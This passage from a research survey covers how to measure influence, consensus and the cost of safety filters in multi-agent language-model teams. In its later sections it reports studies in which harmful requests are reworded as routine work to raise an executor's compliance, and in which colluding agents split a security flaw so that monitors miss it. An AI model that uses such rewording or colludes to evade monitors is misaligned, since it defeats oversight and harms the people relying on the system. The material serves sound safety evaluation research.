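A group can end up in agreement because its members influenced one another or because the model favors one answer from the start. Yang proposes a check that separates the two. Researchers start groups from several different average opinions and record where each group ends. If $m_0$ is the starting average, $p$ the answer the model gives on its own and $\kappa$ the strength of the model's pull, the final average should be

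$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa p.$$

If the agents are averaging, $\kappa$ is near 0, a graph of final against starting averages has a slope near 1, and groups end close to where they started. If the model's own answer determines the result, $\kappa$ is near 1, the slope is near 0, and every group ends near $p$. In Yang's model, $\kappa$ equals the pull in each round divided by $1-\gamma$, so agents that respond strongly to one another also amplify their shared leaning. For example, a pull of 0.1 gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.12 when $\gamma$ is 0.15, and about 0.18 when $\gamma$ is 0.43.

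On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups on all four models ended within about two points of their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude groups ended 46 points lower than they began. The slope was −0.07, so their starting opinions had almost no effect. The formula predicts this drop, since the starting averages were centered on 48 and Claude alone rated the claim at about 2.

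A group can pass the check and still be wrong. Groups were asked what share of the Earth's surface is covered by water, which is about 71%. DeepSeek groups showed genuine averaging by Yang's standard, but a group that started near 15% stayed near 15%. Qwen groups reached almost the same answer wherever they started, so by that standard they showed only the model's prior belief, even though their answer was correct.

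### Influence in pairs and in groups

A link's strength can also change when other agents join the conversation. When opinions were numerical, models responded much more strongly to five neighbors who shared a view than to one. Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.67.

Written arguments reversed the ranking. Yang measured how far each model moved towards a group whose written views differed from its own. Claude and GPT-5.5 scored 0.22 and 0.21, while the other three models scored 0.01 or less. In six-agent discussions, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed, ending with average gaps of 3.0 and 4.6 points between opinions. Opinions within the other groups stayed 59 to 76 points apart on average. DeepSeek's groups remained divided even though it had the highest coupling gain in one-to-one tests.

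Averaging models can't easily explain this, because in them an agent that responds to one neighbor should respond at least as strongly to several who agree. DeepSeek's gain was 0.27 for a single written argument but about 0.01 for a group. Yang suggests that language models may weigh agreement among their neighbors in a way that simple averaging leaves out, but the evidence across 15 models is only suggestive.

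Group scores were a better guide to the final gap. Across 16 models, those with higher scores had smaller gaps (correlation −0.70), though Mixtral-8x22B was a clear exception. Adding links helped only models that responded to groups. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the final gap was about 35 points when each agent heard two neighbors, about 8 when it heard four, and 5 or less when it heard everyone. For the other three models, the gap stayed between about 57 and 80 points.

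These groups had at most ten agents, talked for only four rounds, discussed opinions instead of doing a job, and used no safety filter. Still, the results are a good reason to measure influence inside the team, with the filter on and off, instead of testing two agents alone and assuming the result applies to the team.

### One figure for the whole team

Once every link has a strength, the next step is to summarize the network. The simplest summary is the share of agents in the largest connected part:

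$$G = \frac{\text{agents in the largest connected part}}{\text{all agents}}.$$

This requires a cutoff below which a link no longer counts, and the choice of cutoff can decide whether a team is classed as fragmented. In the pool team, the link between Planner and Checker has a strength of 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.1, all four agents are connected and $G$ is 1, but with a cutoff of 0.3, the team splits into two pairs and $G$ is ½.

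Algebraic connectivity needs no cutoff. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) sets out the calculation. First, write the link strengths in a table $A$ with a row and a column for each agent. Next, write the sum of each agent's link strengths on the diagonal of a second table, $D$. The difference, $L = D - A$, is the Laplacian matrix. If all links work in both directions and have a strength of 1, the chain from Finder to Planner, Checker and Actor gives

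$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, about 0.59, 2 and about 3.41. The smallest is always 0, and the second-smallest, $\lambda_2$, is the algebraic connectivity.

To see why it detects a split, give each agent a number $x_i$, with the numbers adding up to 0 and their squares adding up to 1. The value of $\lambda_2$ is the smallest possible total of

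$$\sum_{\text{links } ij} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between agents $i$ and $j$. In a team split into two pairs, one pair can have ½ each and the other −½ each. Numbers then differ only between agents with no link, so the total is 0. In a connected team, at least one link must join agents with different numbers, and the total stays above 0.

Now reduce one link to the measured strength of 0.2 and leave the rest at 1. In the chain, this is the middle link, between Planner and Checker:

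| Arrangement of the four agents | All links at 1 | One link at 0.2 | That link removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linked | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Chain | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two separate pairs | 0 | – | – |

For the chain, with a middle link of strength $w$, $\lambda_2 = 1 + w - \sqrt{1+w^2}$. The result depends heavily on which measure is used for $w$. The delivery rate of 0.95 gives 0.57, and the uptake rate of 0.80 gives 0.52. By either measure the team seems almost intact, but measured influence gives only 0.18.

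The lower figure means that the agents agree more slowly. If each agent moves in every round by a quarter of the sum of its weighted differences from its neighbors, the largest remaining disagreement eventually halves about every 4.4 rounds in the intact chain and about every 15 rounds in the chain with the weakened link.

Statistical dependence is a particularly misleading source of link strengths. Four copies of a model might never communicate, yet every pair could share 0.32 bits, as in the example about acid. Using those values as link strengths makes the copies look like a fully linked team with a $\lambda_2$ of 1.28, more than twice that of the intact chain, even though no agent influences another.

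Normalizing link strengths can also hide a filter's effect. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a team by a matrix $P$ in which each agent's link strengths sum to 1, then adds up direct and indirect influence over many steps. If a filter halved the strength of all an agent's links, the normalized strengths would stay the same. One of the paper's summary figures, the spectral radius, is always 10 for a well-connected team under the paper's settings. It can help distinguish teams with feedback loops from those without, but it can't show how strong the links are.

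One-way influence needs a separate check. *A Note on Emergent Behavior in Multi-agent Systems Enabled by Neuro-spike Communication* (2025) averages the Laplacian with its transpose, which gives each pair of agents a single strength for both directions. It assumes that every agent can reach every other along some path and that each agent's incoming and outgoing strengths have the same total. Real teams may meet neither condition. If Planner influences Checker with a strength of 0.4 and Checker has no influence on Planner, the average is 0.2, the same as if each influenced the other with a strength of 0.2, even though Checker can't correct Planner. Engineers should also check which agents can reach which others along links that carry real influence.

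A single reading of $\lambda_2$ can mislead when links change. *Connectivity Maintenance* (2020) tracked $\lambda_2$ in a simulated group of robots and found that, from one starting arrangement, the rule meant to bring the robots together split the group. An early reading would not have shown the split. Conversely, when the pool team's links opened in alternate rounds, $\lambda_2$ was zero in every round, but the figures still converged. Averaging link strengths over a period solves this second problem but may hide a short break just when a warning has to get through.

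Even an accurate value of $\lambda_2$ doesn't measure whether the influence is good for the team. Madin and colleagues' patrol robots, for example, were well connected but had false alarms.

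## Measuring consensus

A team can have strong links and still not agree, so researchers also score agreement directly. Five measures are common:

- the share of runs that end with every agent giving the same answer
- the size of the largest group of agents with the same answer
- the spread of the answers
- the number of rounds the agents need
- the share of agents or runs that end on the correct answer

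These measures can rank the same teams in opposite orders.

### What the usual measures miss

In an invented example, four teams of ten agents each decide how many kilograms of chlorine to order. The label calls for 10 kg.

| Final answers | Full agreement | Largest agreeing group | Spread (standard deviation) | Agents with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 10 kg, one at 11 kg | No | 90% | 0.3 kg | 90% |
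| Ten different figures, from 10 to 19 kg | No | 10% | 2.9 kg | 10% |
| Five at 10 kg, five at 50 kg | No | 50% | 20 kg | 50% |
| All ten at 50 kg | Yes | 100% | 0 kg | 0% |

A test of full agreement fails the first three teams equally and passes only the team that will ruin the water. The team split between 10 and 50 kg does better than the team with ten nearby figures when measured by the size of the largest group, but worse when measured by spread. Spread is more useful for a chlorine order, where a kilogram either way hardly matters. The size of the largest group is more informative for a choice of file format, since only an exact match helps. Spread also can't distinguish two equal camps from one outlier, because nine agents at 10 kg and one at about 77 kg have the same standard deviation as the evenly split team.

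Estimating the share of runs that end in full agreement takes many runs. If eight out of ten runs succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Even a precise figure doesn't show what the agents agreed on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups in which any two agents could meet. Each picked one of two words, and both gained points if the words matched. With rare exceptions, groups of every size reached full agreement, so the share of runs in agreement would barely change with group size, but group size affected which word won. For one pair of words, groups modeled on GPT-4o settled on the same word in 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes, and in 72%, 98% and 100% of runs as the groups grew. For another pair, a single Llama agent preferred one word, while groups of six or more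 tended to settle on the other.

If the task has a known answer, researchers can count the runs that end in agreement on that answer. Suppose a filter lowers the share of runs that reach agreement from 90% to 70%, but raises the share of those agreements that are correct from 60% to 90%. Correct agreement then rises from 54% to 63% of all runs, even though fewer runs reach agreement.

The number of rounds to agreement is misleading when some runs never reach it. Suppose ten unfiltered runs all agree after 20 rounds. With a filter, four runs agree after 8 rounds and six have not agreed by the 50-round limit. Averaging only the successful runs makes the filtered team look more than twice as fast. If researchers instead record the six unfinished runs as "more than 50", the median is also more than 50. Averages can also mislead when every run finishes, because a few runs can take much longer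 than the rest. Flint and colleagues found this in groups of intermediate size.

### Twelve clocks in a ring

All these measures describe the group as a whole. Some studies instead score how closely each agent agrees with its neighbors, which is easier to observe in a large network. However, a group can score high on one kind of agreement and very low on the other.

In an invented example, 12 agents sit in a ring and each names a time on a 12-hour dial. Each answer is one hour later than the previous agent's, so the answers go once around the dial and the twelfth is again one hour from the first. Agreement can be scored by averaging arrows of length 1, each pointing from the center of the dial to one agent's answer. The average has length 1 if all the arrows point the same way, and arrows that point in opposite directions cancel out.

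An agent at 3 o'clock has neighbors at 2 and 4. Their arrows lie 30° on either side of its own, so their average points to 3 o'clock and has length cos 30°, or about 0.87. Every agent gets this same high score for agreement with its neighbors. The score for the whole group is called global order:

$$r = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\theta_j\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin\theta_j\Big)^2},$$

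where $N$ is the number of agents and $\theta_j$ is the angle of agent $j$'s arrow. The 12 arrows point evenly around the dial and cancel exactly, so $r$ is 0.

Global order can't distinguish this ring from other kinds of disagreement. If six agents in a row name 12 o'clock and the other six name 6 o'clock, $r$ is again 0. The neighbor scores do distinguish the two cases, because eight agents now score 1 and the four at the borders between the groups score 0. A study therefore needs both measures, with each agent's neighbor score listed instead of the average.

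The arrangement can also last, because an agent that moves towards the average of its neighbors' times is already at that average. On an ordinary number scale, averaging would eventually end the disagreement, because the agent with the highest number has no neighbor above it and must move down.

### Language models on the clock

Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, tested this with 50 agents arranged in a ring, who estimated when an event would peak on a 24-hour clock. Each agent started with a private hint, and the hints went once around the clock in ring order. In most trials, the agents had 30 rounds to update their estimates. They saw only the latest estimates of their nearest neighbors, five or seven on each side in the main comparison, and were told to weight their own estimate and their neighbors'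 equally. The researchers counted a group as synchronized if its global order was above 0.9, and as "twisted" if global order was below 0.1 while average local agreement, including the agent's own estimate, was above 0.7.

The main model, GPT-5 mini, has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. At the minimal setting, local agreement varied widely from one part of the ring to another. At low and medium effort it was much more even, but the group still did not reach consensus. All 20 of those trials ended twisted, meaning that neighbors gave similar times while the group as a whole covered the entire clock, and the average global order was about 0.01.

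More reasoning seems to have kept the group apart by making the agents follow their instructions better. An agent that gives equal weight to itself and its neighbors should move halfway towards them. The agents moved 22% of the way at minimal effort, 47% at low effort and 49% at medium effort, and the more accurate averaging preserved the pattern in the hints. But the starting pattern doesn't explain everything, because when Hirota and colleagues shuffled the hints around the ring, both trials at medium effort still ended twisted, in opposite directions. Two trials are too few to show how often this happens.

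Rewiring the network had the opposite effect. When the researchers swapped links at random, leaving every agent with as many neighbors as before, all 25 trials, on three models, ended synchronized. The ring had kept the group divided with the same number of links per agent, so counting those links would not have revealed the difference between the two networks. The rewired trials with GPT-5 mini used minimal effort, however, so they don't show whether rewiring would also synchronize GPT-5 mini agents that average more accurately.

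These results hardly depend on the choice of cutoffs and time windows. The 20 twisted and 25 synchronized trials kept their labels in all 2,187 combinations the researchers tested. Relying on local scores was risky, because local agreement was almost perfectly even in 90 of the 228 clock trials, and 36 of those 90 groups were twisted.

The experiment is less informative about how often real teams would behave this way, because the hints favored a twist, the agents exchanged only times, and most jobs don't have answers that wrap around like a clock. The event also had no true time, so the experiment couldn't test whether the synchronized groups were more accurate. It didn't include a safety filter, but a filter that blocks messages from distant parts of a network and allows those from nearby agents could remove the kind of links that the ring lacked.

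### Tasks that require agents to differ

Besides the consensus and grouping tasks described earlier, Grötschla and colleagues tested three other kinds of coordination. In all five tasks, agents exchanged messages for a fixed number of rounds and then each gave a final answer. These are the shares of networks of 4 to 16 agents that three of the models solved:

| Task | What the agents must do | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 mini |
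|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Leader election | Choose exactly one leader | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| Matching | Form pairs of neighbors until no two unpaired neighbors remain | 55% | 75% | 12% |
| Coloring | Join groups so that no two neighbors share one | 58% | 62% | 5% |
| Vertex cover | Pick coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | 40% | 73% | 22% |

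GPT-4.1 mini matched the other two models on consensus but almost never solved the coloring task.

Copies of one model could also pass the consensus task without communicating, by favoring the same digit, because agents start with no private information and may choose either value. A comparison with agents that exchange no messages would show how much of the score comes from communication, and without it, a filter that blocked every message might appear harmless.

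The table counts a network as solved only if every agent's answer fits. Grötschla and colleagues also report partial credit, which for coloring is the share of links whose two agents chose different groups. With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises from 58% to 96%, so its failures usually involved only a few clashes. GPT-4.1 mini's rises from 5% to 58%, but this shows little success, since random choices score well above 50%. In a test of safety filters, a single block that made a team fail would show clearly in the strict score but barely change the partial credit. Partial credit would still be useful for showing whether a failed team had come close.

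Scores generally fell as the networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on larger networks, and it solved almost none of the tasks with 100 agents. The transcripts show one way coordination can fail without any disagreement. In a matching task, two linked agents told each other in the second round that they planned to pair with somebody else. Both plans fell through, and one more message could have led them to pair with each other, but neither wrote again and both ended up unpaired.

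Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran the same five tasks on networks of different shapes, with 4 to 100 agents. Only the fully linked network reached consensus consistently, and it took three rounds at every size. But it did poorly on matching, scoring 0.24 with 50 agents, against 0.68 for a network with a few highly connected hubs and 0.80 for a hierarchy. Those two networks had 11 and 13 rounds instead of three, which may explain some of the gap.

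Sparse networks did much worse at leader election in Orogat and colleagues' tests than in the 2025 results, where several models solved nearly every case. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their model may have been weaker at this task. Their results therefore support the claim that the best network depends on the task more than the claim that sparse networks can't agree.

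### Network shape and memory

Consensus scores can vary widely without any filter, even on one task with one model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, studied how agents form conventions, which are arbitrary choices that work only if others make them too. They placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in eight different networks, in which every agent had three neighbors. In every round, two linked agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

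Four of the networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. In the other four, which were more clustered or centralized, messages had farther to travel. Across 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each, the type of network changed what a longer memory did:

| Network and memory | Meetings in which the letters matched, last 50 rounds | Rounds until the number of letters in use settled |
|---|---|---|
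| Short paths, 2 meetings | 99.6% | 419 |
| Short paths, 10 meetings | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered, 2 meetings | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered, 10 meetings | 89.1% | 190 |

A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped falling, even if several remained. Longer memory slowed settling in the short-path networks but made it almost five times as fast in the clustered ones. The clustered groups with long memories settled fastest because each neighborhood quickly fixed on its own letter. Longer memory left more letters in use in both types of network, and clustered networks kept more than short-path networks did.

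A network can therefore have a match rate of 89% and still have a lasting division, as on the clock. Most meetings in a clustered network take place inside a neighborhood, where everyone uses the same letter. Most failures involve agents that connect different neighborhoods. In all eight networks, these agents matched less often than their peers, and the gap was wider when agents had longer memories. Flint and colleagues saw almost no lasting divisions, but their agents could meet anyone and had only two words to choose from.

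A safety filter can change both of these conditions. Permanent blocks alter the shape of the network, and deleting flagged messages from an agent's history shortens its memory. Given these results, the same filter could speed up settling in one team and slow it down in another by shortening memory. A fair comparison keeps the original network and memory limit fixed and changes only whether the filter is on. It also has to cover more than one network, because a result from one may not hold in another.

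### Counting refusals and silent agents

Filters create another problem for consensus scores, because an agent that refuses to answer leaves researchers with no answer to compare. In an invented example, ten agents vote on whether to approve a delivery of acid. Six approve it, one rejects it, and three refuse to discuss acid. Agreement is 86% (six of seven) if researchers drop the refusals, but 60% if they count all ten agents. If consensus requires two thirds of the agents to agree, the group reaches it under the first method but not the second.

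Leaving refusals out of the count can also make a filter appear to increase agreement. Suppose that without the filter, the same six agents approve the delivery and the other four reject it, so agreement is 60%. The filter then makes three of the four objectors refuse to answer. No agent has changed its position, but agreement among the remaining answers rises to 86%. With all ten agents in the denominator, it stays at 60%.

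That count treats a refusal as disagreement, even though the agent might have approved. Researchers can show this uncertainty by giving a range, from 60% agreement if none of the three refusing agents would have approved to 90% if all of them would have. The clearest report gives this range along with the separate counts (six approve, one rejects, three refuse). If all ten agents refuse, dropping refusals leaves nothing to measure, and counting "refused" as an ordinary answer gives perfect consensus even though the agents made no decision. Reporting refusals separately avoids both problems.

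Another option is to reuse an agent's last answer. Hirota and colleagues retried failed requests, and if an agent still gave no usable reply, they kept its previous estimate and continued to show it to its neighbors. This makes sense for a lost connection, and it made no difference to the main labels in their clock trials because failures averaged about 3% or less in every condition. If three agents in ten refused, reusing answers could matter a lot. An agent that approved the delivery in the first round and then refused to discuss it would still count as approving at the end.

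Retries need the same care. Grötschla and colleagues asked agents to try again when a reply had the wrong format. This is harmless if the reply was only missing a bracket, but if it was a refusal, a retry may push the agent into answering. The final score would then not reflect a refusal that would have stopped the team in normal use. Researchers can record results both before and after retries.

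Researchers may also exclude whole runs from the results. In a separate test in which agents scored short passages of writing, Hirota and colleagues excluded 27 of 135 runs because replies were missing or failed, and replaced four of them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert planned 20 runs for each combination of network and memory but kept 18, because some runs hit technical faults in the model provider's service. They argue that those faults were unrelated to the conditions they were comparing. Refusals caused by a filter are related to the filtering being studied, so discarding runs in which too many agents fail to reply would remove the runs in which the filter did the most damage.

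An agent that stays silent towards its peers may still hold a view. A private question at the end of each round, like the one Mansuri and colleagues used to detect withheld dissent, would distinguish an agent that has no answer from one whose answer never reached the others. Suppose seven of ten agents publicly favor the delivery and three say nothing. If the three privately favor it too but can't tell the rest, the group agrees but its communication has failed, and the filter needs repair. If they privately object, the group has a disagreement that its messages don't show, and it should hear the objections before anyone orders the acid.

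## Measuring the trade-off between safety and coordination

Scores for influence and agreement describe how a team behaves, but they can't show whether a safety filter caused that behavior. To decide between the four views, researchers would have to run the same tasks on the same models, change only the filter, and record harm and useful work separately. No experiment described so far does all of this across a range of filter strictness, though most parts of such a test have been done before.

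### Eight versions of one team

The researchers would run each task with eight versions of the team:

- no filter
- a crude filter that can only pass or block a message, at three strengths
- random blocking, at three rates that match the crude filter's
- a finer filter that narrows a message or returns it with a reason

The test needs to cover several filter strengths because performance can drop suddenly. *MUTE* (2026) measured how often teams of game-playing agents won as more of their messages went missing. On several tasks, some methods' win rates collapsed once more than 20–30% of messages were lost. On one of those tasks, the paper's own method still won about 90% of games with nearly 80% of messages missing. Testing at a single strength could miss such a collapse or make it look like the normal effect of filtering.

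Every version would then run under three pairs of conditions: with and without an attacker, on a sparse and a dense graph, and on tasks that do and don't need a peer's message. Runs without an attacker show the damage from false blocks, and runs with one show missed harms. The two kinds of task come from Zhu, who found that hiding a message affected them very differently. Testing eight versions in all eight combinations of conditions gives 64 cells.

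### Why some teams need random blocking

A filter reduces the number of messages and also selects which ones get through. Random blocking at the same rate only reduces the number, so it separates the two effects. If $S_0$, $S_r$ and $S_f$ are the success rates with no filter, random blocking and the filter, the filter's total cost is

$$S_0 - S_f = (S_0 - S_r) + (S_r - S_f).$$

Suppose a team succeeds 80% of the time with no filter, 77% when the same share of messages is blocked at random, and 72% with the filter. Having fewer messages lowers success by 3 points, and the filter lowers it by another 5 because it tends to block messages the team needs. If success under random blocking were 65% instead, the messages blocked by the filter would matter less to the team than messages blocked at random. The same subtraction can separate the two effects on harm.

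*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) reports a similar comparison using a program that was not a safety filter. Each agent in a group held some of the evidence needed to answer a question. The program sent each agent the evidence it lacked, leaving out repeats and the senders' opinions. Accuracy was 39 to 77 percentage points higher than with ordinary messages. A random sample of the same size did not reproduce the gain, so shorter inboxes alone can't explain it.

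A control is also necessary because almost any change to what an agent reads will change some of its answers. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) considered a perfect judge that picks a correct answer whenever an agent gives one either with or without a peer's message. This judge scores higher than the agent working alone, but that gain doesn't prove that the messages carry useful information. The researchers also tried inputs with no information about the answer, such as a message written for a different question. When they matched these inputs to change as many answers as the real messages did, the judge still achieved a median 76% of the original gain.

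Matching the blocking rate takes some care. For each question, receiver and update, *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) delivered the same number of random messages as its selection method did. The random messages also followed the same schedule, so the comparison tests which messages arrive but not when. They contained about 98% as much text as the selected messages. If a filter blocks nothing, random blocking at the same rate also blocks nothing, so the comparison is uninformative.

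The replacement for a blocked message also matters. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) had agents review a question with either a peer's message or a neutral placeholder. GPT-4o-mini answered 34 of 400 questions correctly with the placeholder but incorrectly with the message, and only 5 the other way around. Both conditions involved the same review, so the message itself must have caused most of the damage. By the same logic, a randomly blocked message should leave the same gap or refusal notice as a filtered one.

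Random blocks also tend to be temporary, whereas a filter that reacts to a word the task requires keeps blocking. The filter could then look worse than random blocking only because its blocks last longer. To avoid this, some of the random runs could choose topics at random and block them for the whole run.

### What each view predicts

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
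|---|---|---|
| Filtering breaks up the group | Without an attacker, success falls as the filter gets stricter, especially on sparse graphs and tasks that need a peer's message | Success on those tasks holds steady even under the strictest filter |
| Filtering makes reliable agreement possible | Under attack, filtered teams agree on the correct answer more often than unfiltered and randomly blocked teams | Under attack, filtered teams do no better than randomly blocked ones |
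| Crude refusal causes the loss | The finer filter prevents as much harm as the crude one and costs little or no success | For the same reduction in harm, both filters cost the same amount of success |
| Less coordination can be beneficial | Random blocking by itself reduces harm or raises accuracy | Random blocking leaves harm and accuracy unchanged or makes them worse |

The fourth view depends most on the runs with random blocking. If a filter reduces harm and random blocking doesn't, the benefit comes from stopping particular messages rather than from weakening coordination in general.

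More than one view could be right, each in different cells. A filter might break up a sparse team whose members depend on each other's messages but protect a dense team under attack. With 64 cells, about one in twenty differences would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if none were real. Researchers should therefore choose a few main comparisons before they start, as Siboni and colleagues did.

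### A zero that hides two effects

Suppose a filter raises success by 8 points under attack and lowers it by 8 points otherwise. These effects cancel out in an average over equal numbers of runs with and without attacks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, found a real case of cancellation. They studied a pair of agents in which a planner turns a request into steps and an executor carries them out. They wrote 30 harmful requests and then reworded each as routine work. For example, a transfer of $5,000 to an attacker became a payment on a vendor's invoice. These are the results for an executor on GPT-4o-mini with a planner on Claude Haiku 4.5:

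| What the executor received | Rate of compliance | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The openly harmful request | 43.3% | – |
| The reworded request | 64.4% | +21 points |
| The planner's response to the reworded request | 41.1% | −23 points |
| The same, plus a statement that the planner had approved the task | 43.3% | +2 points |

Rewording the request made the executor much more compliant, but adding a planner offset this. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore suggest that the two changes made no difference.

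The planner seems to have protected the executor mainly by refusing. In a separate breakdown of 30 openly harmful requests, the executor complied in 1 of 16 cases (6.3%) when the planner had refused and in 11 of 14 (78.6%) when the planner had written steps. This suggests that the team's safety depended on one agent's refusals, so a more compliant planner could remove much of the protection. It doesn't prove that writing steps makes a request more dangerous, because the planner probably refused the most blatant requests. When GPT-4o-mini filled both roles, compliance rose by about 17 percentage points from the first row to the last, though that increase could be due to chance.

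The cancellation is uncertain. None of the study's twelve main step-by-step differences stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the total effect of zero has a wide margin of error. The effect sizes also depended on which language model judged the answers. The effect of rewording is more certain, since a larger set of 114 requests gave an estimate of 16 points for this executor, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 24. The study's main set included only five harmless tasks, too few to show how much useful work the planner's refusals would prevent.

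### Plotting harm against success

To compare filters, researchers can plot each filter setting as a point, with harm on the horizontal axis and task success on the vertical axis. They then remove every setting for which another does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining settings form the frontier, and moving between them always gives up some safety or some success.

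Results from ORBIT, a testing framework that Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, describe, provide real points to plot. In one set of tests, agents on GPT-5.4 repaired software faults in a shared body of code. In the hostile runs, one agent also had secret instructions to insert a security flaw. The researchers compared these defenses:

- **Security instruction:** a prompt that tells agents to watch for suspicious changes.
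- **Monitor:** a second model that scores each action for suspicion and blocks it above a threshold.
- **Guardian:** a similar model that also remembers earlier actions.
- **Two-model defense:** a separate model that summarizes the output of tools before the main agent reads it.

| Setting | Successful attacks | Faults repaired, no attacker | A setting that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 72% | 55.5% | Guardian, threshold 0.5 |
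| Security instruction | 64% | 62.5% | None |
| Two-model defense | 48% | 46.5% | Guardian, threshold 0.5 |
| Monitor, threshold 0.5 | 12% | 52.0% | Guardian, threshold 0.5 |
| Monitor, threshold 0.8 | 20% | 58.0% | None |
| Monitor, threshold 0.9 | 30% | 59.5% | None |
| Guardian, threshold 0.5 | 12% | 57.5% | None |
| Guardian, threshold 0.8 | 24% | 55.0% | Monitor, threshold 0.8 |
| Guardian, threshold 0.9 | 32% | 59.5% | Monitor, threshold 0.9 |

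Four settings are on the frontier, but chance could easily change the list. Each row is based on 50 runs per condition, and most of the repair rates are uncertain by about 8 points either way. The monitor and guardian at their strictest had the clearest effect, cutting successful attacks by 60 points, with a 95% interval of 46 to 74. Only the two-model defense detectably reduced repairs, by about 9 points, probably because its summaries left out information the main agent needed.

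The frontier also depends on the type of attack. When two agents colluded by each writing half of a security flaw, attacks succeeded 30% of the time both without a defense and under the strictest monitor. Neither half looked suspicious by itself. Plotting each type of attack separately would show this failure, while a combined plot would make the monitor look moderately effective against every type.

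Success needs to be measured directly, because agents can recover from false blocks. The strictest monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless runs, but the agents tried another way and finished. Repairs fell by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the fragmentation argument, but it is limited because the monitor blocked actions instead of messages and the agents had separate faults to repair.

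### The price of each harm prevented

The frontier narrows the choice of filter but doesn't settle it. Suppose, in an invented case, that a filter cuts the pool team's harmful runs from 6% to 2% and its successful runs from 80% to 72%. In 100 runs it prevents four harms and loses eight successes, so the price is

$$\frac{80-72}{6-2} = 2 \text{ successes per harm prevented.}$$

The filter is worth having only if one harm is worse than two lost successes. It is clearly worth having if the harm is swimmers breathing chlorine gas and a lost success means the manager has to place the order by hand, but probably not if the harm is a duplicate order of test strips.

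A filter can be better than no filter even if its last increase in strictness does more harm than good. Suppose a milder setting of the same filter gives 3% harm and 79% success. Compared with no filter, it prevents three harms for each success lost. Moving from the mild to the strict setting prevents one more harm but loses seven more successes. If one harm is as bad as five lost successes, the strict filter is better than no filter, but the mild one is better than both.

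The number of successes lost per harm prevented also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose harm occurs only under attack, and the filter cuts it from 60% to 20% of attacked runs. If one run in ten is attacked, this gives the 6% and 2% above. If only one in a hundred is, harm falls from 0.6% to 0.2% of all runs. The filter still loses eight successes per hundred runs, so the loss rises from 2 to 20 successes per harm prevented. A laboratory test with equal numbers of runs with and without attacks will therefore make most filters appear to lose far fewer successes per harm prevented than they would in ordinary use.

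### How many runs the test needs

Hagag and colleagues report their success and attack rates with Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If 8 of 10 runs succeed, the interval is about 49% to 94%. (The range of 44% to 97% given earlier for the same result comes from a more cautious method.) If 80 of 100 runs succeed, the interval is still 71% to 87%, so even 100 runs can't rule out a true rate of 72%.

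To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% threshold, each version of the team needs roughly

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For a fall from 80% to 72%, this is about 450. Detecting the fall in harm from 6% to 2% takes about 375. Smaller effects cost far more, and a fall in success from 80% to 76% would take about 1,700 runs per version.

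Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the filter turns success into failure on 10% of tasks and failure into success on 2%, the same net loss of 8 points. A test that compares the versions task by task then needs only about 145 tasks, or 290 runs instead of 900. The reduction is smaller if the agents' results vary a lot when they repeat a task.

Repeating a task also adds less information than trying a new one. Liu and colleagues ran each request three times but averaged the three results before testing for a difference, so their sample size was 30, not 90.

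Estimating how many successes are lost for each harm prevented takes more data than showing that the filter has an effect. With 450 runs per version, the invented filter's estimated ratio of 2 could really be anywhere from about 0.6 to 6, assuming the errors in the two measurements are independent. Researchers could be fairly sure that the filter prevents harm and reduces success, yet be unable to say whether it is worth using.

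Comparing losses between conditions also takes many runs. To detect whether the loss from filtering is 8 points larger on a sparse graph than on a dense one, researchers must test each graph with and without the filter. Each of these four cells needs about twice as many runs as a cell in a study that detects an 8-point loss on one graph.

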